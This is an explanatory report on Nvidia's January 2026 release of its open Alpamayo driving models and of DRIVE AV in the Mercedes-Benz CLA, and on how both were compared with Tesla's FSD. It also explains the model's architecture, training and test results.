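# Nvidia's January 2026 Entry into Competition with Tesla in Self-Driving

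## Where did Nvidia and Tesla stand in driving before 2026?

Nvidia is an American chip company whose processors train and run much of the world's AI. Tesla is an American electric carmaker that sells its own driving system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). On 5 January 2026, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Nvidia released a family of open driving models called Alpamayo and said that its production driving software, DRIVE AV, would ship in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Much of the press saw this as a move against Tesla. Sherwood News' *Nvidia's autonomous tech gives other automakers a chance to take on Tesla* (2026), for instance, described Tesla as doing nearly everything itself and Nvidia as now selling the same pieces to everyone else.

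Nvidia supplied the computer in Tesla's cars from 2016 until 2019, when Tesla replaced it with one it designed itself.

### The SAE levels and "Level 2++"

People use "self-driving" for systems that differ greatly in who is responsible for the driving. The usual scale has six levels and comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry. The table follows *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language version from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

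| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and brief emergency help | Drives, and is fully responsible |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | Drives, and is fully responsible |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Drives, watches all the time, and is fully responsible |
| 3 | Handles all of the driving, but may ask for help | Stays available and takes over on request |
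| 4 | Takes full responsibility for driving within a limited area | Rides |
| 5 | Takes full responsibility on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the levels by the roles that the design gives to the human and the system, regardless of what either actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use rather than the car, so the same car can offer Level 2 on the road and Level 4 in a car park. A Level 2 system does not become a Level 4 system just by getting better. Somebody has to design it to work without a human to fall back on, and accept the responsibility that goes with that.

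The plus signs came from the industry. SAE published the first version of its scale in January 2014, and engineers soon began exploring the space between Levels 2 and 3, according to *'Level 2+'*, an article in SAE International's magazine. They spoke of "enhanced L2" or "Level 2-point-something" until the more marketable "Level 2+" replaced those names. The magazine credits ZF, a large parts supplier, with popularizing the term, while Mobileye, which makes vision chips for driver assistance, credits its own chief executive, Amnon Shashua, with coining it.

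The term arose largely because of cost. Level 3 needs far more computing power, two or three copies of critical sensors and actuators, and a reliable way to check that a driver who has looked away can take the wheel again within seconds. ZF's managers thought car buyers would not pay for that, whereas ZF could supply a package of Level 2 and 2+ functions for well under $1,000. Nvidia adopted the term too. *Leveling Up* (Shapiro, 2019), a post on Nvidia's blog, used it for cars that have sensors on all sides and can change lanes, merge and take motorway exits while the driver remains responsible.

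A second plus, as in "level 2++", usually means the system also handles city streets along a whole route. Nvidia used the term in June 2025, and Mercedes-Benz has applied it to MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, its supervised address-to-address driving system. SAE's list has no such level. The Autopian's *PSA*, an article on a car enthusiasts' site, objects that the label treats a scale of who is responsible for driving as a measure of how sophisticated the system is, and that buyers who already overrate these systems will overrate them more. The objection is correct by SAE's definition, since the Mercedes system and Tesla's FSD are both Level 2 and the driver is responsible for whatever goes wrong in either.

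Level 2 covers very different tasks, from keeping a lane on a motorway to turning across traffic at a junction. The June 2024 blog post *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* proposed a separate grade for Level 2 systems that can also change their route at junctions, which regulators would treat like Level 3. On that view, the main problem with labels like "Level 2+" is that no duties come with them.

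### Four ideas behind the software

Engineers traditionally split driving software into stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, prediction estimates where those objects will go, planning picks a path, and control works the steering and brakes. A team can test each stage alone and find the one that failed, but each stage works only with what the previous one passes along. If perception reduces a worker waving cars around a hole to "pedestrian, standing", the planner gets no information about the waving. An end-to-end model replaces the stages with one trained network that turns sensor input into a driving path and learns largely from recordings of human driving. In June 2025 Nvidia described DRIVE AV this way and wrote that the approach did away with predefined rules. By January 2026 it was describing an end-to-end model for the core driving with a second, "classical"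 safety system running beside it, so it had not dropped the older method as completely as its earlier announcement suggested.

The "long tail" is the industry's name for the many rare situations that together cause most of the remaining difficulty. Nvidia's examples include a lane closure ahead and a vehicle double-parked in a bicycle lane. Each may be uncommon, but there are so many kinds that a car in daily use will keep meeting them, and a network that learns from examples has few examples of each. In an SAE Level 2 car, the driver is supposed to handle these situations, but a Level 4 car must handle them itself. A system can therefore drive smoothly for hours in a demonstration and still be far from ready to drive alone.

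A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers, often billions of them, that were set by training. Anybody who has the weights can run the model and train it further. The developer may still withhold other things needed to rebuild the model, and may not allow others to sell products made with it. Alpamayo 1, the first model in Nvidia's new family, came with open weights and open-source scripts for running it, but Nvidia (2026) listed options for commercial use among the features of future models.

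Distillation transfers a large model's behaviour to a smaller one that can run on a small computer. Engineers run the large "teacher" on many driving scenes, record its outputs, and train the smaller "student" to reproduce them. The student usually loses some ability but runs faster, which matters because a car has to react in a fraction of a second using its onboard computer. Alpamayo 1 has 10 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and Nvidia offered it as a teacher rather than as software to run in the car. Nvidia says the students run on DRIVE AGX Thor, its current in-car computer. To use Alpamayo in a car, a carmaker would still have to distil the model, build the rest of the driving system around it, and test the result.

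### Nvidia as Tesla's supplier, 2016 to 2019

On 19 October 2016, Tesla (2016) announced that every car leaving its factory now had the hardware for full self-driving. This included eight cameras, ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a new computer with more than 40 times the power of the old one. The news site Electrek (2016) identified the computer as Nvidia's DRIVE PX 2 and reported that buyers would pay $5,000 or $8,000 to switch on the features, depending on the option. In its quarterly results of 10 November, Nvidia (2016) confirmed that DRIVE PX 2 was the platform for a new Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in the Model S, the Model X and the upcoming Model 3.

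Nvidia supplied the computer, and Tesla was responsible for the driving software. Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla had dropped the vision chips and software of its previous supplier, Mobileye, and would develop its own tools for recognising what the cameras saw. Tesla had also left out lidar, the laser sensor that Google and Ford were using. Apart from the large exception of the main chip, Tesla's preference for in-house development was already visible in 2016, and commentators would contrast it with Nvidia's model in 2026.

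Tesla replaced Nvidia's computer in its cars with its own in the spring of 2019. On 3 April, Tesla (2019) told investors that its "FSD computer" was in production and would enable full self-driving through later software updates. Two and a half years earlier, the company had said its cars already had the hardware they needed. At an investor day on 22 April, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the Model S and Model X had switched from Nvidia's computer about a month earlier, and the Model 3 about ten days earlier (Hull and King, 2019, *Musk Boasts Tesla Has 'Best Chip in the World'*). Samsung would make the chips in Texas. Musk called the chip the best in the world "by a huge margin".

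Nvidia disputed the comparison within days. Musk's team had compared Tesla's two-chip computer, which performed 144 trillion operations per second, with a single Nvidia Xavier chip, which Nvidia sold for driver assistance and not for full self-driving. Csongor argued in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that the fair comparison was with DRIVE AGX Pegasus, an Nvidia computer rated at 320 trillion operations per second. MIT Technology Review likewise put Tesla's board at less than half the power of Nvidia's equivalent. Nvidia had the stronger argument on raw speed, but Csongor gave no figures for price or electricity use, which both matter to a company that fits a computer to every car it sells. Tesla only needed a chip that suited one set of software in a handful of models.

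Csongor ended his post by arguing that every carmaker would need computing power on this scale, that only Nvidia and Tesla could provide it, and that only Nvidia's was "an open platform" on which others could build. Nvidia had lost Tesla as a customer for in-car computers, though not for the chips that train AI models in data centres, and was presenting itself as the supplier for all of Tesla's competitors.

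At the same investor day, Musk predicted that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road in 2020 with nobody inside. Tesla instead kept selling FSD to owners as a system that needs an attentive driver, and did not open a robotaxi service until 2025, in Austin, Texas.

### Nvidia's other customers and the Mercedes-Benz partnership

Nvidia had always had customers in the car industry besides Tesla. It dates its first chip designed for autonomous driving to 2018. By February 2019, two months before Tesla's investor day, Volvo Cars had chosen Nvidia's DRIVE platform for Level 2+ cars due in the early 2020s, and the parts suppliers Continental and ZF were building driving computers around it. These customers could use as much or as little of Nvidia's software as they liked, so the carmaker or its supplier could still do much of the work of making the car drive.

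The agreement with Mercedes-Benz went further. On 23 June 2020 the two companies announced plans to develop a computing system together and put it in all next-generation Mercedes-Benz cars from 2024 (Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia, 2020). According to Shapiro's *Mercedes-Benz, NVIDIA Partner to Build the World’s Most Advanced, Software-Defined Vehicles*, Nvidia would provide the Orin in-car computer, the data-centre equipment for training and testing, and its complete driving software, including perception, mapping and planning. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, called the agreement the biggest partnership of its kind in transport. Mercedes-Benz would be able to add functions after the sale and charge for them, as Tesla already did.

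The cars promised that day were to start in 2024 and drive regular routes from address to address "autonomously". The first Mercedes-Benz on the new software platform, the CLA, came in 2025. In January 2026, Nvidia described the CLA's system as enhanced Level 2, which assists a driver from address to address but does not yet drive autonomously.

Meanwhile Nvidia was turning its driving software into a product for any carmaker. At an event in Paris in June 2025, it announced that DRIVE AV was "in full production" and that customers could license all or part of it. Drivers did not yet have the whole system, since seven months later Nvidia was still giving a future date for its address-to-address driving on American roads. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, the company reported having several hundred partners in the car industry. It grouped what it sold them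 under DRIVE Hyperion, a reference design that combines in-car computers with matching sensors.

Nvidia had released the first version of its open model, which its researchers called Alpamayo-R1, before CES, at the NeurIPS research conference in early December 2025. It was for non-commercial use and came with the AlpaSim simulator, but few people outside the field paid attention. By January 2026, Nvidia had also been selling car computers for years, including to Tesla at one time, and had been working on Mercedes-Benz's driving system since 2020. The news at CES was the combination of a driving model that outsiders could download and a launch date for Nvidia's full software in a car that ordinary people could buy.

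## What did Nvidia announce in January 2026, and why was it read as a challenge to Tesla?

On 5 January, Nvidia described its driving model, Alpamayo, in a press release without mentioning Mercedes-Benz. It described DRIVE AV, the software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, in a separate blog post that leaves out Alpamayo. On stage that day, however, Jensen Huang presented the model and the car as parts of one system, and many journalists reported them that way. Several of the comparisons with Tesla depended on combining the two.

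### Tools for developers, and software for one car

Nvidia released Alpamayo in three parts for developers of driving systems. Alpamayo 1 is a model that takes in video and outputs a path for the car and the reasoning behind it. AlpaSim is a simulator in which traffic responds to the simulated car, so developers can see what happens after a mistake. The third part is a dataset of more than 1,700 hours of driving recorded in many places, including rare and difficult situations.

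Nvidia wrote that the models serve as teachers "rather than running directly in-vehicle". Developers could distil Alpamayo 1 into smaller models, or keep it in the data centre to grade other models' driving or label recordings. Only later models in the family would allow commercial use. Nvidia has since extended the family from 10 billion to 32 billion parameters.

Nvidia's stated goal was Level 4. The carmakers Lucid and JLR (Jaguar Land Rover) and the ride-hailing company Uber gave approving quotes for the release. Nvidia described them only as "showing interest", and none of their executives named a car or a date.

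DRIVE AV is software for a car that people can buy. Nvidia wrote that the Level 2 version in the CLA would choose lanes, make turns, and yield to or steer around pedestrians and cyclists in city traffic. It would also park in tight spaces, and drivers could adjust the steering while it was working.

Mercedes-Benz sells the system as MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO. It set a U.S. price of $3,950 for three years, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal (2026). Mercedes-Benz had been selling a system of the same name in China since late 2025, but it developed that system with Momenta, a Chinese partner, and worked with Nvidia on the one for Western markets. The Chinese sales therefore did not show that Nvidia's software was ready.

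A carmaker could therefore download Alpamayo 1 that week but was not permitted to build a commercial product on it. To sell a car with the software Nvidia was preparing for the CLA, it would have to license DRIVE AV.

### How the keynote joined them

Huang introduced Alpamayo on stage as a system that takes in camera images and controls the steering, brakes and accelerator, according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*. He then showed a video of a car driving through San Francisco. He described self-driving as a stack of layers, in which Alpamayo was the model and "the application above that is the Mercedes-Benz". He said Nvidia would keep updating the car with new versions of Alpamayo.

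Huang also said that the safety system includes an evaluator that chooses between the car's two sets of driving software. Alpamayo drives when the evaluator is confident that the situation is safe for it, and otherwise the classical software takes over. If Huang meant the model that Nvidia had just released, this contradicts the press release, where Nvidia described that model as a teacher that stays out of the vehicle.

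Nvidia then repeated Huang's version in its own summary of the keynote, reporting that he had announced the "first passenger car featuring Alpamayo", the CLA. Journalists who merged the two announcements were therefore following the company. In a live blog for Tom's Hardware, Kampman (2026) called the CLA the first autonomous car "powered by Alpamayo". TechSpot reported that the Alpamayo platform would debut in the CLA later that year. Electrek's *Nvidia unveils open-source AI for autonomous driving* (2026) listed "the new Alpamayo reasoning capabilities" among the features the car would ship with.

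Some reporters were more careful about how they linked Alpamayo to the Mercedes CLA. The Information wrote that "tech based on Alpamayo" would help power the car. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) described Alpamayo in one item and a Mercedes with Nvidia's "driver assistance software" in the next.

A later Nvidia blog post by Soares, *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, may reconcile the two accounts. Soares wrote that the Alpamayo family lets outside developers do research and build their own software, while within DRIVE AV "these AI capabilities are further refined, optimized and engineered for production". The most likely explanation is that Nvidia uses the name both for the models it gives away and for the research behind them, and that the CLA was to carry smaller models related to the public one. But the post doesn't establish how much of Alpamayo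 is in the CLA, because Soares was writing about a future Level 4 S-Class and also put Alpamayo "at the core of this work".

Quartz's account of a test ride suggests that the first version would have only part of it. Nvidia told the reporter about a "make the car think" phase, in which a passenger could ask the car to speed up, pull over or go around the vehicle in front. Quartz presented this as Nvidia's pitch for the next era of driving software.

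If the CLA ran the public model, any company could have downloaded the core of a rival to Tesla's FSD for free. If it ran a production system that Nvidia had spent years building with Mercedes-Benz, a competitor to Tesla would need a contract with Nvidia and a lot of engineering for its own cars.

### The promised dates

Huang also gave a much earlier date for the American launch than the one on Nvidia's blog. Xinzhou Wu, the head of Nvidia's automotive division, gave another schedule, which Hawkins reported in the Verge article *I tested Nvidia's Tesla Full Self-Driving competitor*.

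| Who gave the date | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Huang, in Rev's transcript | First quarter of 2026 | Europe in the second quarter, Asia in the third and fourth |
| Nvidia, in its DRIVE AV post | "Expected by end of this year" | No date |
| Mercedes-Benz, in Claims Journal | "Later this year" | On sale in China since late 2025 |
| Wu, in Hawkins's article | First half of 2026, with the whole country covered by the end of the year | No date |

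Reporters who relied on the keynote generally repeated Huang's date of the first quarter. Electrek put it in its headline, and Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) also gave it. Gizmodo's *Mercedes-Benz Chases After Tesla's FSD With MB.Drive Assist Pro* (2026) said the system should appear in new cars from the spring. One day after the keynote, CleanTechnica's *Mercedes Launches Parking Lot to Destination Driver Assist in USA* (2026) reported that Mercedes had already launched it.

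Some of these people may have been giving dates for different events. The CLA was already in production, and a carmaker can sell a car before it switches on the city-driving software. Wu also distinguished between a first release and nationwide coverage. Neither point explains Nvidia's blog post, in which the company said address-to-address driving would first arrive on American roads at the end of the year.

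Huang also did not control the release he was promising. Hawkins noted that carmakers decide when to release Nvidia's software and in which models, and Quartz reported that nothing would reach customers until both companies agreed it was safe. Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, was in less of a hurry. He called the system "a very sophisticated level two" and told a panel at CES, according to Constellation Research, "You don't have to be the first". He said what mattered was that the product was robust.

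The later date was closer, though still optimistic. By November 2026, Mercedes-Benz was planning to give selected owners in California early access in December and to launch in the rest of the United States in spring 2027, according to Bierenkoven in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*.

Wu's plans extended well beyond the CLA, with a small Level 4 trial in 2026 and robotaxis with partners in 2027. He planned for Nvidia's software to reach privately owned self-driving cars in 2028, as well as cars that let the driver look away on the motorway. None of this was available as a product in January. Axios contrasted Huang's talk of a world in which every car drives itself with the fact that Nvidia's robotaxi test was still at least a year away.

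### What the comparisons with Tesla rested on

Reuters made the simplest case for competition. Tesla was the only carmaker selling a system in the United States that could follow a whole route through city streets under a driver's supervision, and Mercedes-Benz was about to sell another. The argument rests on two similar Level 2 products in the same market and does not depend on Alpamayo. Gizmodo made the same comparison in its headline, in which Mercedes "chases after" FSD, and was clearer that Tesla was ahead. The argument's weakness was that Mercedes's system was not yet on sale in the United States.

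Hawkins went further and concluded that Tesla should be worried, based on a ride of about 40 minutes through San Francisco in the passenger seat, with a driver at the wheel. The car dealt with four-way stops, double-parked cars and a truck blocking a junction, and Hawkins judged that it could "go toe-to-toe with FSD" in the most complex conditions. Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive team, said that in tests on long city routes, drivers had to take over about as often in Nvidia's car as in Tesla's. Wu made a similar claim to Quartz, but neither Quartz nor Hawkins gave any numbers from those tests.

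A good ride is weak evidence, and this one is weaker still because Nvidia's engineers had already worked on the streets where reporters saw the car. Kani told Quartz that Nvidia had driven a version of the same route some weeks earlier and the result was "really bad". Its engineers picked out the hardest situations, added data, generated artificial variations and came back six weeks later with a much better car. That is an impressive rate of improvement, but a buyer in another city would not have the advantage of driving on a route the engineers had worked on.

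Kani also told Hawkins that Nvidia was moving fast. In the comparison given, Tesla had needed about eight years to reach city driving and Nvidia would need about one. Quartz explained that Nvidia was counting only the step from motorways to city streets. Kani said the company had worked on autonomous driving for more than ten years, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

Other writers saw Alpamayo as the threat. Tesla North's *Nvidia Announces New Self-Driving AI to Rival Tesla FSD* put the model "at the core" of DRIVE AV and treated the CLA as the first car to have it. The headline fairly describes the Mercedes system, but the article attributed the research model's features, such as its size and its written reasoning, to a product that Nvidia had not said would have them in that form.

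Electrek described Nvidia as aiming to be the "Android of Autonomy". Many phone manufacturers install Android, Google's operating system. The comparison likens Tesla to Apple, which keeps its operating system for its own phones. Electrek argued that most established carmakers cannot build a self-driving system alone and could now "just grab Alpamayo and run it on Nvidia chips". Nvidia would profit because developers who started with its free model would come to depend on its other software and hardware.

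The argument about Nvidia's motives is convincing, and Huang more or less confirmed it on stage when he asked companies to "use a little bit of NVIDIA wherever you can". The comparison with Android fits Alpamayo less well. Alpamayo 1 was only a starting point for development, so a carmaker could not put it in a car and sell it the way a phone maker can with Android.

The carmaker would also need its own data, since Nvidia expected developers to train the model further on recordings from their own fleets. At 30 miles an hour, 1,700 hours of driving comes to about 51,000 miles. In *Did Nvidia Just Unleash a Tesla-Killer?*, Duprey (2026) put Tesla's supervised driving at 7 billion miles. Not all of those miles become training data, but the gap is still very large.

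DRIVE AV is more like Android, since carmakers can license and ship it, but it is not the part that Nvidia gave away. Electrek concluded that such systems could start to become a commodity if Mercedes shipped a car in the first quarter with abilities like FSD's, on a system any carmaker could buy. Mercedes did not ship such a car by the end of that quarter.

Despite a more dramatic headline, Duprey concluded in an article for the investment site 24/7 Wall St. that Alpamayo "isn't an immediate Tesla-killer" but could wear down Tesla's lead by helping its rivals. The argument was mostly about car sales. Tesla's deliveries had fallen 8.6% in 2025, and more cars with good driving software would give buyers more reasons to go elsewhere. Duprey also wondered whether Tesla was panicking, because it had announced that it would stop selling FSD outright and offer it only by subscription. There was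 no evidence that Nvidia had prompted the change, and Duprey suggested that Tesla might also have made it to encourage more owners to take FSD.

SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims New AI Tech Brings 'Humanlike Thinking' To Self-Driving Cars* (2026) most directly corrected the view that Nvidia was offering Alpamayo as a ready-made competitor to FSD. It described Alpamayo as something closer to a teacher that carmakers and researchers could adapt, which agrees with the press release. But the article also blurred this distinction by naming the CLA as the first car to deploy Alpamayo, as Nvidia's summary of the keynote had done.

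Sherwood News argued that other carmakers could now buy what Tesla had built for itself. It cited the model, the Mercedes software, and the suppliers and sensor makers that Nvidia had added to DRIVE Hyperion. Musk replied that he was not losing sleep over it, though Tesla's shares fell that day. S&P Global's *Nvidia Alpamayo democratizes autonomy and shifts value away from in-house stacks* described Nvidia as moving from selling computing power towards selling the "foundational vehicle intelligence" itself. On this view, Tesla's competitors are still the other carmakers, and Nvidia makes it easier for them to catch up.

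Several writers who compared the companies also found "rival" an awkward word for a supplier. Hawkins suggested that a race between the two might be "the wrong frame", because Tesla buys tens of thousands of Nvidia's chips to train its own models, and Nvidia would profit even if Tesla won. Quartz wrote that Nvidia was trying to sell driving software that carmakers could adjust and put in their own cars, rather than to "out-Tesla" Tesla.

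That reading became easier to defend later in the year. In May, Axios' *Nvidia's push to dominate self-driving cars* (2026) described Nvidia as wanting to become the industry's "foundational platform", with customers free to use all or only some of its technology. The CLA itself had yet to challenge Tesla. In November, after a ride in San Francisco on a trip that Mercedes-Benz had paid for, Hogan wrote in *I Tried Mercedes MB.Drive Assist Pro* that FSD was "about to have a real challenger".

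## How does the Alpamayo model drive?

Alpamayo 1 takes in camera video and a record of the car's recent motion. It produces an explanation first, then a path for roughly the next six seconds. Engineers call this kind of system a vision-language-action model (VLA), because it takes in images and text and produces both words and actions. Cao, Che, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia described in *Alpamayo-R1* how they built and tested the model. They hoped that words would help with the long tail of rare situations, because a model may do better in them if it first works out which parts of the scene matter.

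### From camera images to tokens

A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are small pieces of text, images or other data represented as numbers. In Alpamayo, a part of the network called the vision encoder turns each camera image into tokens. It divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, which gives a grid of 32 columns and 20 rows. It then halves the grid's resolution in both directions, leaving 16 columns and 10 rows, or 160 tokens.

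The cars that collected Nvidia's training data had seven cameras, which would produce 1,120 tokens at every moment. The model also needs images from several moments to detect how things are moving. More tokens take longer to process, and the team wanted the model to produce a new path about every tenth of a second.

The model can therefore also use a more compact encoder, which first combines the images from all cameras into a "triplane", three flat grids at right angles to each other. These are like a floor plan and two side views of the space around the car. In the team's example, the floor plan has 12 × 12 patches and each side view has 12 × 6, which makes 144 + 72 + 72 = 288 tokens, however many cameras the car has. For seven cameras, that is about a quarter of the 1,120 tokens otherwise needed.

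The compression has little effect on accuracy. In a test with four cameras, the predicted paths were 4% less accurate with a triplane encoder that used 45 tokens per image than with the standard encoder. Flex, an encoder that compresses images from several cameras and moments together, used only 8 tokens per image, and its paths were 2% more accurate than the standard encoder's.

For their main experiments, however, Cao and colleagues kept the standard encoder and used only two forward-facing cameras, one with a wide view and one with a narrow, magnified view. Most of their results therefore come from a model that received no images of what was beside or behind the car, which is where much of the danger in a lane change comes from.

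### From a reason to a path

The model's backbone, its largest part, takes in the image tokens along with tokens for the car's motion over the past two seconds and, optionally, a navigation instruction. The backbone is Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia had trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video to prepare it for use in robots and vehicles. It produces the explanation one token at a time. At an all-way stop, for example, the explanation mentioned the stop sign, a black SUV and a white pickup truck that the car had to let through, and driving straight on afterwards.

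The model generates the explanation before the path, so the part of the network that computes the path can use the explanation. The path has 64 points, ten for each second. For each point, the model outputs two controls, the car's acceleration and the curvature of its path. Curvature is zero on a straight road and 0.02 per metre on a bend with a radius of 50 metres.

A short set of equations turns these controls into positions. Engineers call it the unicycle model, because it treats the car as a single wheel that rolls in whatever direction it points. Let *v* be the speed, *θ* the heading, *x* and *y* the position, *a* the acceleration, *κ* the curvature and Δt the time step of 0.1 seconds. A prime marks the value one step later:

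- v′ = v + a·Δt
- θ′ = θ + κ·(v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²)
- x′ = x + ½·Δt·(v·cos θ + v′·cos θ′)
- y′ = y + ½·Δt·(v·sin θ + v′·sin θ′)

Suppose the car is travelling along a straight road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and the model outputs steady braking of 2 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the car has slowed to 9.8 m/s and travelled 0.99 metres, which is the average of the two speeds multiplied by the time. It stops after five seconds and 25 metres, at the fiftieth point. The acceleration has to be zero for the other 14 points, because further braking would move the car backwards in the equations. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, at a steady 10 m/s, the heading changes by about 1.1 degrees at each step.

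Nvidia first tried training the model on positions directly, but recorded positions contain sensor noise, and the model often learned worse from them. The unicycle equations also rule out some impossible paths, such as the car sliding sideways into the next lane.

A smaller network, the "action expert", produces the controls using flow matching. It starts with random values for all 64 points and moves them towards a plausible path in a few steps. At each step it uses the backbone's processed version of the images, the motion and the explanation.

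To train this network, the researchers mix the controls from a real drive with random noise, and the network learns to output the direction from the noise to the real value. If the real acceleration is −2 and the random value is +1, the direction is −3. A perfectly trained network that takes five equal steps would go from +1 to 0.4, −0.2, −0.8, −1.4 and finally −2. Different random starting values can lead to different paths, which is useful because a driver behind a parked van might reasonably wait or go around it.

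Flow matching is also fast. In the team's measurements, it produced a path in 8.75 milliseconds, while producing the same path token by token took 222 milliseconds. In a separate comparison with a more compact token method, flow matching was only slightly faster but produced much better driving. Acceleration was comfortable in 97% of the flow-matching paths and 44% of the token-based ones, and with flow matching the simulated car went about twice as far between incidents that were its own fault.

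### How Nvidia labelled the reasons

To learn to give reasons, the model needed recordings of driving with explanations. Cao and colleagues found problems in existing collections. Some explanations, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply any action. Others listed things that didn't affect what the driver did, such as sunny weather or a wide road.

The third problem was that labellers watched the whole clip before writing. If the car slows two seconds into a clip and a pedestrian steps out at five seconds, a labeller may write that the car slowed because of the pedestrian. A model trained on this label learns to name causes it has no evidence for.

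Nvidia's replacement is a dataset called Chain of Causation. Nvidia selects clips in which the driver clearly made a decision, then marks the moment just before the car responds, usually by half a second. The labeller lists whatever could matter in the two seconds before that moment, such as a red light, a stopped car or a row of cones. The labeller uses the next six seconds to identify what the driver did, but only after making this list.

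The decision must come from a fixed list of seven ways to manage speed and eight ways to position or steer the car, with at most one from each group. Finally, the labeller writes a short explanation connecting the decision to the causes already listed. For example, the labeller might write that the car moves slightly to the right within its lane to leave room for construction barriers.

The dataset has 700,000 video segments. The team planned for people to label or check about a tenth of the data. AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure.

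To check the automatic labels, the team had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about 2,000 examples. The labels scored 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form explanations did. Using GPT-5 both to write and to grade labels could have inflated that result, but when the team compared GPT-5's grades with people's, they agreed 92% of the time.

Even good labels are only an observer's account of why the driver acted, since nobody asked the drivers. Someone who slows down behind a bus may have been looking for a parking space. The model therefore learns to give the explanation a sensible observer would give, which is often but not necessarily right.

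### Training in stages

The model first learned to predict paths from 80,000 hours of driving in more than 1,700 cities and 25 countries. For this stage, the researchers turned each path into 128 tokens, two for each point, so the backbone could learn paths the same way it learns text. They trained the action expert to produce the same paths by flow matching, without letting its errors change the backbone.

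The team then used supervised fine-tuning on Chain of Causation to teach the model to imitate both the explanations and the paths. The team found that the model still had serious faults. It sometimes mentioned things that were not in the scene, or missed things such as construction barriers. Its path could also contradict its explanation. In one example, the explanation had the car stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but in the path it stayed stopped.

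The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers for the same scene and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score had three parts:

- A large AI model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against the label.
- A simple program compared the explanation with the path. It classified the path's movements (for example, as gentle braking or steering left) and gave 1 if they matched the explanation and 0 if they did not.
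- A formula penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to produce and grade many answers for each scene. The researchers therefore focused on scenes where the probabilities the model gave its own answers didn't match the answers' scores, and mixed in a similar number of random scenes.

Other developers cannot repeat this training, so they can't rebuild the model to find out where a fault came from. KE:SAI, a research group that builds open driving models, points out in its post *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) that Nvidia released neither the 80,000 hours of driving used to train Alpamayo 1 nor the training recipe. The 1,727 hours that Nvidia published in January are about 2% of that amount.

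### What the tests measured

Most of the published results compare a model that outputs reasons and a path with a similar one that outputs only a path. The figures below are from the first version of the paper, and the ranges are the team's margins.

| Test | Path only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary recorded drives | 0.834 m | 0.794 m |
| Path error, difficult recorded drives | 0.994 m | 0.868 m |
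| Simulations in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulations with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Simulated distance between incidents | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| The same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |
| Computing time for one path | 29 ms | 99 ms |

Nvidia's claim of "up to" 12% better planning comes from tests on recordings of difficult drives. The model produced six possible paths for each recording, and the researchers measured how far the closest one was from the path the human driver took over the next six seconds. This measure is generous because a car can follow only one path and might not choose the best of the six. On ordinary drives, the improvement was about 5%.

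The team also tested a model that named simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", without giving causes. Its error on the difficult drives was 0.928 metres, about halfway between the other two. So roughly half of the improvement came from naming a manoeuvre before producing a path, and the rest came from giving the cause.

Comparing paths with recordings also doesn't show how mistakes build up. The *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition run by Nvidia, KE:SAI and the University of Hong Kong, describes how a small planning error changes what the car sees next and the risks it then faces. AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, can test this because it reconstructs real streets in three dimensions and generates new camera images when the car leaves the recorded route.

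The claims of 35% fewer off-road events and 25% fewer close encounters come from simulations of 75 difficult scenarios, each 20 seconds long. The off-road rates amount to about 13 of the 75 scenarios for the path-only model and 8 for Alpamayo, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. Close encounters fell from about three scenarios to two, well within the margins of error, so the 25% figure means very little. When the team counted only close encounters that were the car's fault, the distance between incidents was practically the same for both models.

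The simulation was also simpler than real traffic. Other vehicles and pedestrians repeated their recorded movements whatever the simulated car did, so no vehicle braked to let it in. The researchers excluded incidents in which the car strayed more than four metres from the recorded route, because the simulated images become unreliable there. This was sensible, but it may have removed some of the car's worst mistakes from the results.

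Cao and colleagues also tested the model in a real car. They reported that it handled complex city situations without human intervention, and showed it waiting at a red light and then turning. They did not report the number of miles or trips, so the test shows that the model can drive a real car but not how often a human would have to step in.

Alpamayo took 99 milliseconds to produce a new path in a benchmark on an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell, a powerful workstation graphics card, not on Nvidia's in-car computer. Generating a 40-token explanation took 70 of those milliseconds. At 10 m/s, the car travels about one metre before the new path is ready.

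The 12% improvement came from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, not the 10-billion-parameter model that Nvidia released. The paper does have evidence that size helps, since a 7-billion-parameter version had 11% less path error than a 0.5-billion one on ordinary drives. But it used only the small model to compare giving reasons with giving none on difficult drives. Nvidia later repeated the old figures in its description of Alpamayo 1.5, the next model in the family, next to a leftover note to update them "when have 10B model".

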